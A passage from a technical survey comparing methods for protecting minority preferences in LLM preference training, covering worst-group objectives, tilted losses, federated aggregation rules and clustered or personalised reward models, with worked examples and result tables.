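max over λ of Σ λₖ · (loss of client k)

where the weights λₖ are never negative and add up to 1. The worst possible mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so unless the developer restricts the allowed mixes, training works to lower that one loss.

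A later method, q-FFL, is less extreme. It raises each client's loss to the power q + 1 before adding them up, which makes a client's weight in the gradient proportional to its loss to the power q. *SCAFF-PD* (Yu, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2023) shows that the agnostic objective, q-FFL and the plain average are all special cases of one formula, the sum above minus a penalty for uneven weights. With the paper's preferred penalty, the objective equals the average loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 2ρ, provided that no weight falls to zero. A large ρ gives the plain average, and ρ = 0 gives the agnostic objective.

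Suppose nine clients have a loss of 0.2 and the tenth has a loss of 2.0. The objectives then differ greatly in how much they favour the tenth.

| Objective | Weight of the tenth client |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% |
| Variance penalty, ρ = 1 | 26% |
| Average over the worst-served fifth | 50% |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 53% |
| q-FFL, q = 2 | 92% |
| Agnostic | 100% |

### Worst-group training on preferences

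Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the agnostic idea to DPO by minimising the highest DPO loss of any group. Training keeps one weight per group. Each step draws a preference pair, raises the weight of that pair's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. The method also corrects for group size, so a large group gains no advantage from supplying more pairs.

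The weights depend on each group's accumulated loss, so a small gap matters if it persists. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5, and the step size for the weights is 0.01, the worse-served group has about 88% of the weight after 1,000 steps.

Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name or description in the prompt, so the model can learn to answer the same question differently for each group. Their analysis relies on the fact that the ideal policy is then the same with or without the worst-group objective, since improving the answers for one group need not change those for another. Reweighting still helps because real models have limited capacity and training data, and training stops early. On survey data about global issues, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups' losses.

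Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, deal with data in which nobody has recorded the groups. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. For any sufficiently distinctive group, they compare the reward it gets from the shared model with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The gap is at least

constant · ε · (1 − the group's share of the population)

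where ε measures how much more the group's choices differ from those of some reference group than any other group's choices do. The last factor rises only from 0.5 to 0.99 as a group shrinks from half of the population to 1%, so in this bound a group's distinctiveness can matter more than its size.

MaxMin-RLHF tries to infer the groups from annotators' choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best explains all of that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model, at each step, on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. The result is still one policy, so it cannot serve every group as well as separate models would, and can only change how the shortfall is divided among the groups.

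It is hard to decide which group is worst off because, under the Bradley–Terry model, choices reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well but could make that group look the best served. The procedure therefore needs a convention for putting the groups' rewards on a common scale, and that convention can determine which group gets help.

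In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were of equal size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. This fell to 48.8% when the first group had twice as many annotators, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it had ten times as many. The model's accuracy on the first group's choices rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

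The researchers then trained language models on three such pairs of groups. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences.

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10 A to 1 B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| Single reward, equal numbers | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
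| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

MaxMin beat the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for group B, without any loss for group A. But its reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of annotators from each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and it shows a gain of 2 to 8 points for group B. The test had only 50 prompts, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. After four rounds, the method had placed every annotator in the correct group, though real annotators are unlikely to fall into two such distinct types.

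### The conflict with filtering

Tilted losses show how closely protecting a minority and filtering out errors are related. For a tilt t, the tilted loss is

(1/t) · log( average of e^(tℓ) )

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to e^(tℓ). A positive tilt favours examples with high losses, and a negative tilt favours those with low losses. As t approaches zero the formula becomes the plain average, and at the two extremes it becomes the highest and the lowest loss.

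In this example, nine preference pairs have a loss of 0.2 and a tenth has a loss of 2.0. DPO already gives a longer gradient to a badly ranked pair, so the table shows both the high-loss pair's weight and its share of the combined gradient length, assuming the pairs are otherwise alike. The last column uses the earlier example, in which ten people judge the same two responses and nine prefer a. It gives the margin for a at which training settles, 2.2/(1 + t) for any tilt t above −1.

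| Tilt | Weight of the odd pair | Its share of the gradient length | Margin when one person in ten dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 76% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 2.2 |
| −1 | 2% | 8% | grows without limit |

At a tilt of −1, the tenth person's judgement no longer stops the margin from growing, just as if a filter had deleted it. At a tilt of 1, the dissent halves the margin. The loss is 2.0 whether the tenth person was sincere or clicked the wrong button, so the positive tilt that protects a sincere dissent also lets a mistaken click move the model a long way towards a response that nobody wanted.

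DPO limits how strongly one label can pull on the model, which helps protect against malicious annotators. A positive tilt also weakens this protection. With a tilt of 1, the pull before rescaling is e^(−m), which has no upper limit, so a reversed label on a pair the model otherwise ranks correctly and confidently could dominate a batch.

Combining an agreement filter with worst-group weighting might not solve the problem. If the filter has removed a group's distinctive pairs, the group's loss on the remaining pairs may be low, and the reweighting step would treat the group as well served. A developer would have to measure each group's loss on unfiltered data.

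Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, try to get both kinds of protection by applying one tilt across the classes in a client's data and another across the examples within each class. A positive tilt across classes helps a class that the model handles badly, while a negative tilt within classes discounts corrupted examples. Zhang and colleagues rate this combination as high on both fairness and robustness, but conclude that no setting is optimal for both.

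FedTilt was tested on image classifiers after 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images were corrupted. It was more accurate than plain averaging by 2.9 percentage points on handwritten digits, 0.2 on clothing images and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and its results were slightly more even across clients. Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client, did slightly better than FedTilt on the digits but was only 34.8% accurate on clothing and 52.7% on CIFAR-10. FedTilt also trains personal models, so not all of its gains come from the shared model.

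The best settings varied with the kind of noise in the data. With corrupted pixels, all three datasets did best with a negative tilt across classes, which takes weight away from badly handled classes. With another kind of noise, the best settings for digits and clothing were 50 across classes and −10 within them. A developer who doesn't know what kind of errors the data contain would struggle to choose the settings.

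Applied to preferences, the two-level approach would use a positive tilt across groups and a negative tilt across the people or pairs within each group. Like ConGrad's per-group quota, it would not protect dissenters within a group.

### Four ways to combine groups' rewards

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* compares four rules for combining groups' scores into one reward: the minimum, the maximum, the average and an adaptive rule. The researchers tested all four on the same task, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys, with each country as a group. Gemma either predicted how popular each answer would be or ranked the answers. A small model of each country's opinions scored the result, and a server combined the scores using one of the rules.

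The adaptive rule gives more influence to groups with low past scores. For example, two groups with past scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would get coefficients of 0.27 and 0.73. If the current scores are similar enough, the rule switches to a plain average. This table shows results for the ranking task when both training and evaluation used the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly. The fairness index is 1 when every country has the same score.

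| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the most even scores, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the results table lists that figure as its average. Training on the minimum, which was meant to protect the worst-served country, produced the lowest worst-country score of any rule.

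Other rules did better in some tests. When the model learned to predict the answers' popularity using a reward based on KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, the researchers also checked how well it ranked the answers. The worst country's rank correlation was 0.33 with the minimum, 0.29 with the average and 0.18 with the adaptive rule. With two other rewards for the popularity task, the adaptive rule and the plain average gave practically identical results, probably because the countries' scores were similar enough to trigger the switch to averaging. The researchers acknowledge that these survey questions may be an easy case for reconciling groups. The results give little reason to expect a rule designed to help the worst-served group to do so reliably.

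### Equal progress and preference strength

A method can also require every update to help everyone, rather than singling out the worst-served group. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from MGDA's shortest weighted average of the gradients. This average improves all the objectives it draws on at the same rate, so an objective that has almost finished improving slows the rest. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length or squared length before finding the average, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster.

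The difference matters for a minority preference that nobody opposes. In the earlier dialect example, the majority's gradient is s and the minority's is s + e, with s and e equally long and at right angles. If the minority supplies 10% of the pairs, plain averaging gives e a tenth of the weight of s. MGDA gives e no weight, because s alone is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Once the model has learned the majority's preference, the majority's gradient is zero and MGDA stops, leaving the dialect preference unlearned. GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length, gives e about 41% of the weight of s.

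GAPO's experiments concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, not groups of people. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94. Training for helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77. These scores came from the same reward models used in training.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different imbalance, in which common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones. This can happen in ordinary DPO because every pair uses the same constant β and frequent kinds of pairs supply more of the gradient. MixDPO replaces β with a random variable and learns its distribution along with the model, without needing group labels.

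On PRISM, a dataset with a wide range of annotators, MixDPO raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with a lognormal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. Both versions also increased the average margin across demographic subgroups. But on Anthropic's HH dataset, which covers a narrower range of values, the gamma version lowered Pythia's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while the lognormal version raised it slightly.

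MixDPO learns one distribution for the whole dataset, so it doesn't identify which preferences are strong. Its gamma version may even work against some dissenters. In ordinary DPO, the pull of a pair approaches a fixed maximum as the model ranks it more and more wrongly, but in the gamma version it eventually shrinks towards zero, much as it does with a negative tilt. Imai and colleagues also state that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

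### Who defines the groups

Worst-group methods protect only the groups that someone has chosen to distinguish. Taik and colleagues criticise federated fairness research for treating clients as the parties to protect without asking whom they represent. If the clients are hospitals, for example, a model can be equally accurate across them and still be less accurate for some patients than for others in the same hospital. Similarly, when the groups are languages, a model can perform equally well across them and still serve minorities among a language's speakers poorly.

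Defining more and smaller groups creates a statistical problem because each group has less data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the theoretical guarantee for agnostic learning depends on the client with the fewest examples. A client such as a phone may hold only a few hundred, so the paper pools clients into larger domains. When groups are small, the one with the highest measured loss may just have an unlucky sample or several bad labels, and training would then mostly fit that noise.

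MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups, but this requires knowing which labels came from the same person and choosing the number of groups in advance. It puts people whose type is too rare to get its own reward model into a larger group. Even when a group is defined correctly, giving it extra weight may mostly teach the model generic preferences, as the earlier experiment with national reward models suggests.

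### What the majority gives up

A strict worst-group objective allows any increase in the better-served groups' losses if it reduces the worst-served group's loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on nine groups and 1.0 on the tenth, while a second has 0.9 on the nine and 0.95 on the tenth. The agnostic objective favours the second model. The variance penalty with ρ = 1 favours the first, scoring it at 0.31 and the second at about 0.91, where lower is better. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and examine a mixture of average and worst-group loss.

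How much the majority loses depends on whether the groups' preferences are compatible. In a small test of MaxMin-RLHF, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews with a positive tone and did not care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short, with little apparent loss for the majority. This is good evidence that reweighting can preserve a minority preference that nobody opposes.

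### When groups want opposite things

If nine people in ten prefer response a, the tenth prefers b, and the model cannot tell who is asking, minimising the higher of the two groups' losses gives a margin of exactly zero. This leaves the ratio between the two responses' probabilities where it was before preference training. MGDA and GAPO reach the same result, because the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions and no update helps both. If the starting model already strongly favoured a, the minority gains only protection from a further shift towards a. The majority may reasonably object that its preference counts no more than the minority's, even though nine times as many people hold it.

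Adding information to the prompt removes this deadlock. With Ramesh and colleagues' group labels, the two people's prompts differ, so their gradients need not be exact opposites. The model must then be given the user's group, or infer it, when it answers.

After observing the negative minority margins under DPO, Yao and colleagues proposed Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which instead has the model choose an opinion before it writes. For a survey question about the European Union's response to climate change, the opinions range from "very good job" to "very bad job". One part of the loss trains the model to choose each opinion as often as people in the group hold it. The other part is DPO with the chosen opinion in the context, so the loss compares a critical answer with others only when that opinion is critical. With this method, margins for both the most common and the least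 common opinions rose during training.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia-2.8B's choice of opinions and each country's survey results, where zero is a perfect match. Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training and trains the model to imitate example answers.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
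| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the match much worse than after supervised fine-tuning, while the new method improved it. Training with each part of the loss separately showed that most of the improvement came from matching the frequencies. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues for this test, but the method also gave the closest match on real film reviews, where the trained model chose a star rating first.

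The method needs data with stated opinions or ratings, which most preference datasets lack, and a separate model for each group. It also gives only limited representation. In the climate example, 8% of respondents thought the EU was doing a very bad job. A perfectly calibrated model would express that view in 8% of its answers, so a person who holds it would still get an answer based on another opinion 92% of the time.

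## Clustered and personalised models

Reweighting cannot resolve a direct conflict between groups that share one model, but developers can train several models or add adjustable parts to one. They can then use unusual gradients to decide which groups get their own model, whereas an agreement filter would drop those groups' data.

### Sorting clients instead of discarding them

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) starts with ordinary federated training and runs it until the average update is close to zero. If some clients' own updates are still large, their data must favour different changes to the model. The server then splits the clients into two groups, keeping the cosine similarity between updates from different groups as low as possible, and trains a separate copy of the model for each group. It can split those groups again in the same way.

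If each person in the earlier ten-person example is a client, shared training stops at the balance point, where the dissenter's gradient cancels the other nine combined. The dissenter's gradient has a cosine similarity of −1 with each of the others, so clustering gives the dissenter a separate model.

Sattler and colleagues state that their method always performs at least as well as ordinary federated learning, because it splits the clients only after shared training has converged. Clients can keep the shared model if a split does not help them. But a model trained on a very small cluster may fit that cluster's few examples better and new examples worse.

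Clustering by gradient could also group people by the wrong differences. Clusters of preference gradients from ten languages might reflect grammar and vocabulary more than what people want, as the translation experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest. The Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), by Ghosh and colleagues, clusters by loss instead. The server sends several models to every client, each client picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server averages the updates for each model separately.

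Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a similar procedure for preferences in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. Their method, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors, which are language models that read a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. Each selector first trains on randomly chosen clients. The server then periodically assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss on that client's data. If too many clients fit one selector best, the server moves some to another to keep the clusters the same size. Finally, the selectors vote on new pairs of responses, and DPO trains a single language model on the majority's choices.

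Equal cluster sizes and the final majority vote both disadvantage small minorities. If ten of 100 clients share an unusual preference and there are three clusters, they make up at most about 30% of any cluster. With five clusters they could make up half of one, but the other four selectors would still outvote that cluster's selector. Wu and colleagues use several selectors partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit one selector's mistakes. A majority vote serves that purpose better than it protects minority preferences.

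The clusters did not reliably help even on average. One test measured how often another language model rated Gemma-2B's summaries above human-written ones. Using three clusters raised this win rate from 77.3% to 83.8% with selectors based on Gemma-2B, but lowered it from 86.7% to 78.5% with selectors based on the smaller Qwen-2. Wu and colleagues suggest that the annotators, who had met regularly to agree on standards, disagreed too little for clustering to matter. In a second test, on question answering, the clients differed mainly in the topics of their questions. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the final model served each cluster in either test.

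### A personal model with a shared base

*Ditto* (2020) proposes giving every client a personal model but keeping it close to a shared one. Client k chooses its personal model vₖ to minimise

(loss of vₖ on client k's data) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²

where w is the shared model and λ controls how strongly the personal model is tied to it. With λ at zero, each client trains alone. As λ grows, the personal models approach the shared one.

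This lets a server use a robust aggregator without completely overruling honest dissenters. In the earlier example with one parameter, seven clients' data favour 0 and three clients' data favour 1, so the median sets the shared value to 0. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its favoured value, the three dissenters' personal models settle at 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.91 when λ is 0.1. If the three are attackers, the seven honest clients' personal models still settle at 0, the value their data favour.

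A client whose data contain mistakes also gets a personal model that partly fits those mistakes. But this mainly harms that client, whereas giving extra weight to high losses in a shared model would spread the harm to everyone.

*Ditto* reports accuracy similar to or better than that of other personalisation methods, with slightly less variation between clients. Robust aggregation of the shared model could improve the personal models further. In the later FedTilt experiments, however, Ditto fell far behind plain averaging on two of the three sets of corrupted images. Tying a personal model to a robust shared one apparently does not guarantee good results when the client's own data are poor.

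For languages, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, train a shared starting point and then adapt it separately to each language. They use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for parameters ω that minimise the average over languages of

loss of language i at ω − α · (gradient of language i's loss at ω)

Each language's loss is measured after one step of size α on that language's own data, so training favours a starting point from which every language can improve quickly. Ordinary joint training is the special case where α is zero.

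Joint training and MAML can settle at quite different points. Suppose one language's loss is lowest at 0 and has curvature 1, while another's is lowest at 1 and has curvature 0.25. Joint training settles at 0.2, close to the first language's optimum. With a step size of 0.5, MAML settles at 0.43, because one step on the first language's loss covers more of the remaining distance to its optimum.

Lin and colleagues applied this to DPO and to reward models for RLHF. They trained the starting point on several languages, then adapted it with as few as 100 preference pairs from a target language. This raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. For French, a starting point trained on Romance languages did no better than one trained on distant languages such as Vietnamese and Hindi. Arabic might therefore benefit too, even though it has no close relative in ConGrad's set of languages.

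With more data, the advantage over joint training disappeared in the larger of the two models, BLOOM (7.1 billion parameters). The table gives percentage win rates against the untrained model. "Joint start" means joint training on other languages followed by the same adaptation.

| Target language | Pairs | DPO alone | Joint start | MAML start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8,000 | 64.9 | 56.9 | 65.2 |
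| French | 40,000 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 |

With the much smaller Gemma model, MAML stayed ahead even at 40,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues contrast their method with filters for conflicting gradients but do not test one. Adapting to each language separately removes the competition between languages in the final stage, so a preference that only Catalan speakers hold no longer has to agree with the consensus among speakers of other languages. It does not protect Catalan speakers who disagree with most other Catalan speakers. The win rates also reflect typical preferences in the data and reveal little about rare ones, because the judge was a reward model trained on the whole preference dataset.

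### Finding types that nobody recorded

EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, tries to infer annotators' types from their choices. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each latent preference type, and repeats two steps:

- For each annotator, it multiplies each type's share of the population by the probabilities that the type's model gives to all of that person's choices. After rescaling, the results are the probabilities that the person belongs to each type.
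- It trains each copy with DPO, weighting every annotator's pairs by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type, and then updates the types' shares.

It takes more evidence to assign an annotator to a rare type. Suppose a minority type makes up 10% of the population, and an annotator makes a series of choices that each have a probability of 0.7 under the minority's model and 0.4 under the majority's. After one choice, the annotator has a 16% probability of belonging to the minority. This rises to 51% after four choices and 91% after eight. Such an annotator who supplies only one or two labels will mostly train the majority's model.

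Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from survey results in four countries, with 32 answers per person. British people were the smallest group, at 15%. Accuracy in predicting their choices rose from 68.1% with one DPO model to 71.0% with the best EM-DPO model. But accuracy for Indonesians, the next smallest group, fell from 73.2% to 71.5%, and the average over the four countries rose by only about half a point. These figures somewhat overstate EM-DPO's accuracy, because the researchers used each country's evaluation data to pick the best model for that country.

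Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, make the choice of model depend on the prompt and on a description of what the user wants. Their system has several small scoring modules, called heads, on top of one frozen reward model. A router gives each head a weight. In the first stage, the heads and the router learn together from ordinary preference pairs. In the second, the router learns from about 50 examples per attribute that come with a description, such as a request for scientific rigour. For each example, the new target weight is proportional to

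old weight × e^(−loss of the head / τ)

If two heads start with equal weights, τ is 1, and the heads assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the user's choice, the targets become 0.75 and 0.25. The router then learns to predict such targets from the prompt and description, so it can serve new users who have not labelled anything.

On RPR, a dataset in which each pair comes with the user's criterion, MiCRo averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. Accuracy rose from 33% to 81% for scientific rigour, but fell from 84% to 75% for storytelling and from 68% to 63% for creativity. When both systems instead learned from a large general dataset, MiCRo's average advantage on RPR was only one percentage point. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments rely on explicit and partly synthetic descriptions of what users want, while real users often don't state their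 wishes.

MoPLEx, by Li and colleagues, addresses the problem that rankings may be too short to identify the types. It uses the base model to generate extra responses to each prompt and places them below all the responses annotators ranked. To save computation, it calculates exact scores for only a few responses and estimates the others from gradients. It then alternates between assigning rankings to types and retraining a model for each type, much as EM-DPO does.

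The researchers tested this on two datasets. The types were four quality criteria in UltraFeedback and 12 demographic profiles in Persona. The table shows, in percent, how often each method assigned a ranking to the correct type and how often it correctly predicted which of two responses ranked higher.

| Method | Criteria: type | Criteria: ranking | Profiles: type | Profiles: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
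| One DPO model | – | 58.2 | – | 57.7 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 60.6 | 18.4 | 49.8 |
| EM-DPO | 26.9 | 59.3 | 18.3 | 49.6 |
| MiCRo | 26.6 | 57.7 | 19.6 | 53.2 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

Random assignment among four types would be right 25% of the time, so the three earlier methods barely found the criteria. On the profiles, they predicted rankings less accurately than a single DPO model. Splitting people into the wrong groups can therefore be worse than not splitting them.

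MoPLEx did far better on both datasets, but not all of its gain came from separating types. With the extra responses and only one type, it still scored 65.5% on the criteria, compared with 58.2% for DPO. It also scored slightly below DPO on truthfulness, one of the four criteria.

Li and colleagues found that over 81% of the extra generated responses scored below the original ones, which supports ranking them last. But if a minority would prefer one of the generated responses to every response the annotators saw, MoPLEx trains that group's model to rank it last. Li and colleagues warn that the method may also learn false links between preferences and demographic groups.

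### Reward models for individual countries

When a dataset records annotators' countries, a developer can skip the search for types. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* is another version of the research on national reward models that supplied the earlier figures on generic and distinctive choices. It adds an experiment on reducing the influence of pairs that conflict with a general-purpose reward model. The weight of a pair is

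min( e^(score of chosen − score of rejected), 1 )

where both scores come from the general-purpose model. Pairs on which that model agrees with the annotator keep their full weight. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower than the rejected one, the weight falls to 0.14. This is close to an agreement filter, except that it measures agreement with reward scores instead of gradients.

The table gives average accuracy over seven countries, in percent. Distinctive choices are those that contradict the general-purpose model.

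| Training pairs | All choices | Distinctive choices |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| All, conflicting pairs downweighted | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Distinctive only, equal weights | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Distinctive only, conflicting pairs downweighted | 62.7 | 40.6 |

The first two rows directly compare the same training with and without the weighting. The weighting lowered overall accuracy by one point, but it lowered accuracy on distinctive choices by nine points, a third of its original value. By the definition of silencing used here, the weighting silenced distinctive preferences, and a developer who checked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed.

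The paper presents this drop as a benefit, because the aim is to avoid learning extreme opinions. Some of the most heavily downweighted pairs look like errors. One response in these pairs, about slices of cheesecake, ended in stray computer code. Another described a political party as one for white middle-aged people, which may have been the kind of opinion the annotator wanted.

The method in the last row, which selects distinctive pairs first and then reduces the weight of the strongest conflicts, improved accuracy on distinctive choices by 13 points without lowering overall accuracy. This result did not fully carry over to a larger reward model, Tülu 3, where the same method scored 61.1% overall, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

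### How much data a separate model needs

Training a separate model for a group prevents the majority's labels from outweighing the group's, but it leaves less data to learn from. Suppose exactly half of a large population prefers formal answers, and a developer wants to estimate the share in one group. The developer can use the population's 50% or rely only on labels from the group. If the group's true share is 60%, its own labels give a smaller expected squared error once there are more than 24 of them. If the true share is 52%, it takes more than 624. Separate models therefore make sense when a group's preferences differ greatly from the population's, while pooled data is usually better when the differences are small.

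Methods that share some information between users can reduce this problem. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three preference datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. The most accurate was a single reward model that also learned a short numerical description of each user. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6%.

However, the method with the best average was not the best at protecting minority preferences. In one dataset, Personal-LLM, a majority vote matched the choices of one of the eight simulated users only 33% of the time. A single reward model failed to learn this user's preferences, the method with the best average succeeded only partly, and a separate model preserved them. The separate models had plenty of data in this test, but few real minorities would have that much.

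More clusters would protect smaller groups, but each cluster would have fewer examples, and some people would still disagree with the rest of their cluster. In MoPLEx's tests, using more than 12 types brought no significant gain. An agreement filter inside each cluster would compare people with others who have similar preferences, so it would make fewer mistakes. It would still remove the views of anyone whose type was too rare to form a cluster.

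### New users

A model for each group helps only if the system matches each user to the right one. New users usually have not supplied any preference pairs, and a wrong guess could give them the opposite of what they want. Dong and colleagues tested how well models adapt to new users with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs each. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using one model for everyone. A method trained to predict preferences from a few examples performed almost as well as reward models trained on a user's full data.

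Even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who just wants an answer. The users were also simulated and chose with perfect consistency, so real people would probably need to supply more. A system could instead ask people to describe what they want, as MiCRo does, or guess their preferences from their country or language. Guessing requires no effort from the user but would misplace people whose preferences differ from their group's.

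### Effects on safety and reasoning

Personalisation can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it separately for individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The drop was substantial with the two synthetic datasets, where users disagreed strongly. With the third, which contained real people's judgements of summaries, scores stayed about the same, but personalisation improved predictions very little.

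Some of the decline in safety scores may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. The decline in reasoning is harder to defend, because a user with unusual tastes still needs correct answers. Developers would have to test safety and reasoning in every personalised model, including those for small groups with little test data.

Shen and colleagues propose auditing MiCRo's heads with existing safety datasets and switching off any head that gives unusually high scores to responses the datasets mark as rejected. This could catch a head that has learned malicious preferences, but it could also switch off one that represents a sincere minority view about what counts as offensive, because the datasets record their own annotators' majority judgements. The audit would then make the same mistake as the agreement filter, but remove a whole group's preferences at once.

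### When everyone must share one policy

Separate models suit differences in tone, length or local custom. They are less suitable for decisions that affect other people, such as whether to help someone make a weapon. A public body may also need to give every citizen the same answer, and some developers can afford to run only one model.

For these cases, Chidambaram and colleagues add a step that combines the models from EM-DPO into one. They define a type's regret as

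(average reward from the type's own model) − (average reward from the shared model)

with both rewards measured by that type's preferences. Training starts with equal weights for all types. It runs DPO on a few batches, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to types with high regret, and repeats. The aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible.

Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards does not change its regret, which avoids MaxMin-RLHF's difficulty in comparing rewards between groups. Regret also accounts for what a group could have had, so a group that would be hard to please even with its own model does not automatically get priority.

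In the simulation with four countries, the new method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. Choosing at random among the separate models gave 3.54, so having a model for each type was of little use until the researchers combined them carefully. Under ordinary DPO, Mexico had the largest regret although it supplied 30% of the users, while Britain, with half as many, had a regret of 0.78. Protecting only the smallest group would therefore have missed the country with the largest regret. On the dataset of simulated personalities, the new method reduced the largest regret only from 4.14 to 3.44.
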